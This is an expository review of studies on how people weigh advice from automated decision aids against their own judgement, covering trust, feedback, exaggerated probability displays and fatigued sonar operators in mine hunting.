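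Another model fits the results about as well. It assumes that a person who disagrees with the aid gives way with a fixed probability, however sure they are. Bartlett and McCarley find it less plausible, because it fits only if people range evenly from those who never give way to those who always do. Under the first model, a supervisor sensibly overrules the classifier mainly when her own evidence is strong, whereas under the second the strength of her evidence doesn't affect whether she overrules it.

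Earlier research found that people also adjust too little when experimenters change the costs of errors. Suppose a supervisor moves her threshold only half as far as the 20-to-1 costs require, to −6.5 decibans instead of −13. She would then leave alone objects that are up to 18% likely to be mines.

Probabilities help in some tasks. Parmar (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions*, tested a simulated aid that estimates the probability that a route will pass within 20 nautical miles of a dangerous storm in the next 45 minutes. People made better decisions with the aid than with a picture from ground-based weather radar alone, and a more accurate aid helped them more. The aid spares pilots from predicting a storm's movement themselves from a picture that may be 14 minutes old. But people also did better with Bartlett and McCarley's aid than with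 no advice, so Parmar's result doesn't show that people combined the probability well with their own reading of the radar.

### Trust, self-confidence and feedback

People might use an aid badly because they misjudge whether they or the aid is better at the task. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019), 80 students in Tel Aviv sorted intact products from faulty ones by the length of bars in a picture, first alone and then with an aid that displayed "Sort out" or "Pass". Alone, they averaged a d′ of 1.79. Half of them then worked with an aid that was better than they were, and half with one that was worse. Within each group, half learned after every decision whether they had been right. Correct decisions earned points that served as tickets in a lottery with prizes of about $28.

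The last column below comes from the contingent-criterion model and assumes that the aid's errors were independent of the students'.

| Aid | d′ of the aid alone | Student with aid, no feedback | Student with aid and feedback | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the student | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.48 | 2.8 |
| Worse than the student | 1.05 | 1.60 | 1.61 | 2.0 |

Without feedback, the better aid did not reliably improve on the students' unaided performance. Feedback brought them nearly to the level of the aid, but still not above it. The worse aid made them worse than they were alone, with or without feedback. (Some of this loss may be due to tiredness, because the aided block came last and was more than three times as long.)

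Wiczorek and Meyer say the students should have ignored the worse aid because it couldn't improve their sensitivity. That is true if the aid only repeats what a person can already see. But if its errors are independent of the person's, even a weak aid provides some evidence, and a person who gave it a small weight could have reached a sensitivity of 2.0.

According to a common hypothesis, people rely on an aid when they trust it more than they trust themselves. On a five-point scale, the students rated their confidence in their own decisions at 3.5, their trust in the better aid at 3.4 and their trust in the worse one at 2.5. The hypothesis could explain why they used the better aid too little, but not why they used the worse one at all. Reliance was correlated with trust (0.31), but self-confidence did not predict it. The correlation seems to pool both groups, so it may partly reflect that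 students with the better aid had good reason to trust it and rely on it more. Feedback made students follow the better aid more often but did not increase their trust in it.

Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people treat an aid as a teammate, so they take some of its advice out of courtesy but also feel that they should contribute. Their experiment didn't test this. They recommend that a person and an aid share a decision only if they use different information or methods, and that otherwise the better of the two should decide alone. By that standard, a supervisor who sees only the same photograph as the classifier may have little to add.

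Feedback would also be harder to arrange at sea. The crew learns what an object really is only if they search it, so a supervisor may never find out about the mines she left alone.

### Exaggerating the probability to compensate

If people respond too weakly to probabilities, engineers could exaggerate the figures on the display. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested a version of this idea. It draws on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people make risky choices. In this theory, people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller, roughly according to

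perceived probability = p^γ / [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

Nizri and colleagues took a γ of 0.71 from an earlier survey and displayed probabilities transformed by an approximate inverse of this function, so that people would perceive the calibrated probability. Their formula turns 72% into 87%, 44% into 47% and 10% into 4.5%.

The participants were American online workers, who each saw 20 predictions. In one task, 150 people saw a probability of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve a loan, then saw the probability that the borrower would repay it and could change their rating. Four groups saw either uncalibrated or calibrated probabilities, with or without the correction. A fifth group saw corrected probabilities followed by random outcomes.

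Calibration alone hardly changed how closely people's ratings followed the displayed probabilities. Adding the correction to calibration significantly increased this correlation in both tasks. Trust ratings did not differ reliably between the versions, except for the one with random outcomes.

The weak effect of calibration is unsurprising, because the uncalibrated network had an expected calibration error of only 9 points for rain and 6 for loans. The higher correlation doesn't show that people made better decisions. Someone who cancels a picnic at 30% and someone who cancels at 70% may both follow the forecast closely, but they can't both be right if each kind of mistake is equally bad for both of them. The correction also pushes most probabilities towards 0 or 100%, and people may find extreme figures easier to respond to. The results from the group with random outcomes don't rule this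 out, since they show only that people pay less attention to predictions that keep turning out wrong.

The correction could be dangerous in mine hunting. An object with a true probability of 10% would appear as 4.5%, just below the 4.8% threshold for 20-to-1 costs. A supervisor who knew the costs and applied the threshold correctly would leave the object alone when she should search it.

The stakes in the loan task were small. Workers earned an average bonus of 31 cents, and approving a bad loan changed the bonus by as much as refusing a good one. The points in Wiczorek and Meyer's study and in Bartlett and McCarley's third experiment were also symmetrical. The best threshold was therefore 50% in each case, so none of these experiments shows how people combine advice with their own judgement when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

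### Trained operators on real sonar data

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, analysed data from 36 active-duty US military personnel formally trained to find threats on the sea floor. Participants searched sonar data from practice missions, into which the researchers had inserted artificial targets. They completed four sessions during about 24 hours awake, at 7:00, 18:00, 0:30 and 7:00 again. In three of the sessions, a program circled possible targets, and participants accepted or rejected each circle. They also rated their confidence in each detection from 1 to 5. Participants received a flat $525, so mistakes did not reduce their pay.

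When participants were alert, the circles made no measurable difference. Participants found 79% of the main targets with or without the circles. They accepted 27% of the wrong circles and rejected 22% of the correct ones, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.4 for telling the two apart. For security reasons, Smith and colleagues don't disclose the program's accuracy, so outsiders can't calculate how well an ideal combination of the program's and participants' judgements would have done.

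The share of targets that participants found with the circles did not fall when they were tired, and was still 78% in the last session. It is unclear whether the program protected them from the effects of fatigue, because there was no late session without the circles. Practice may also have hidden some of the effect of fatigue, since everyone did the tired sessions last.

However, their confidence became less informative. Smith and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated correct detections from false ones, on a scale where 0.5 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. The score fell from 0.75 when participants were alert to 0.70 in the last session. The evidence for this drop is only moderate, but in real operations the ratings influence which vehicles or divers the navy sends to confirm or neutralise a threat.

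A commander can also double-count evidence at that later stage. If an operator rates a detection 4 out of 5 partly because the program circled it, a commander who treats the circle and the rating as independent counts the circle twice. Asking operators for a rating before the circle appears would keep the two separate, but operators would first have to search without the circle.
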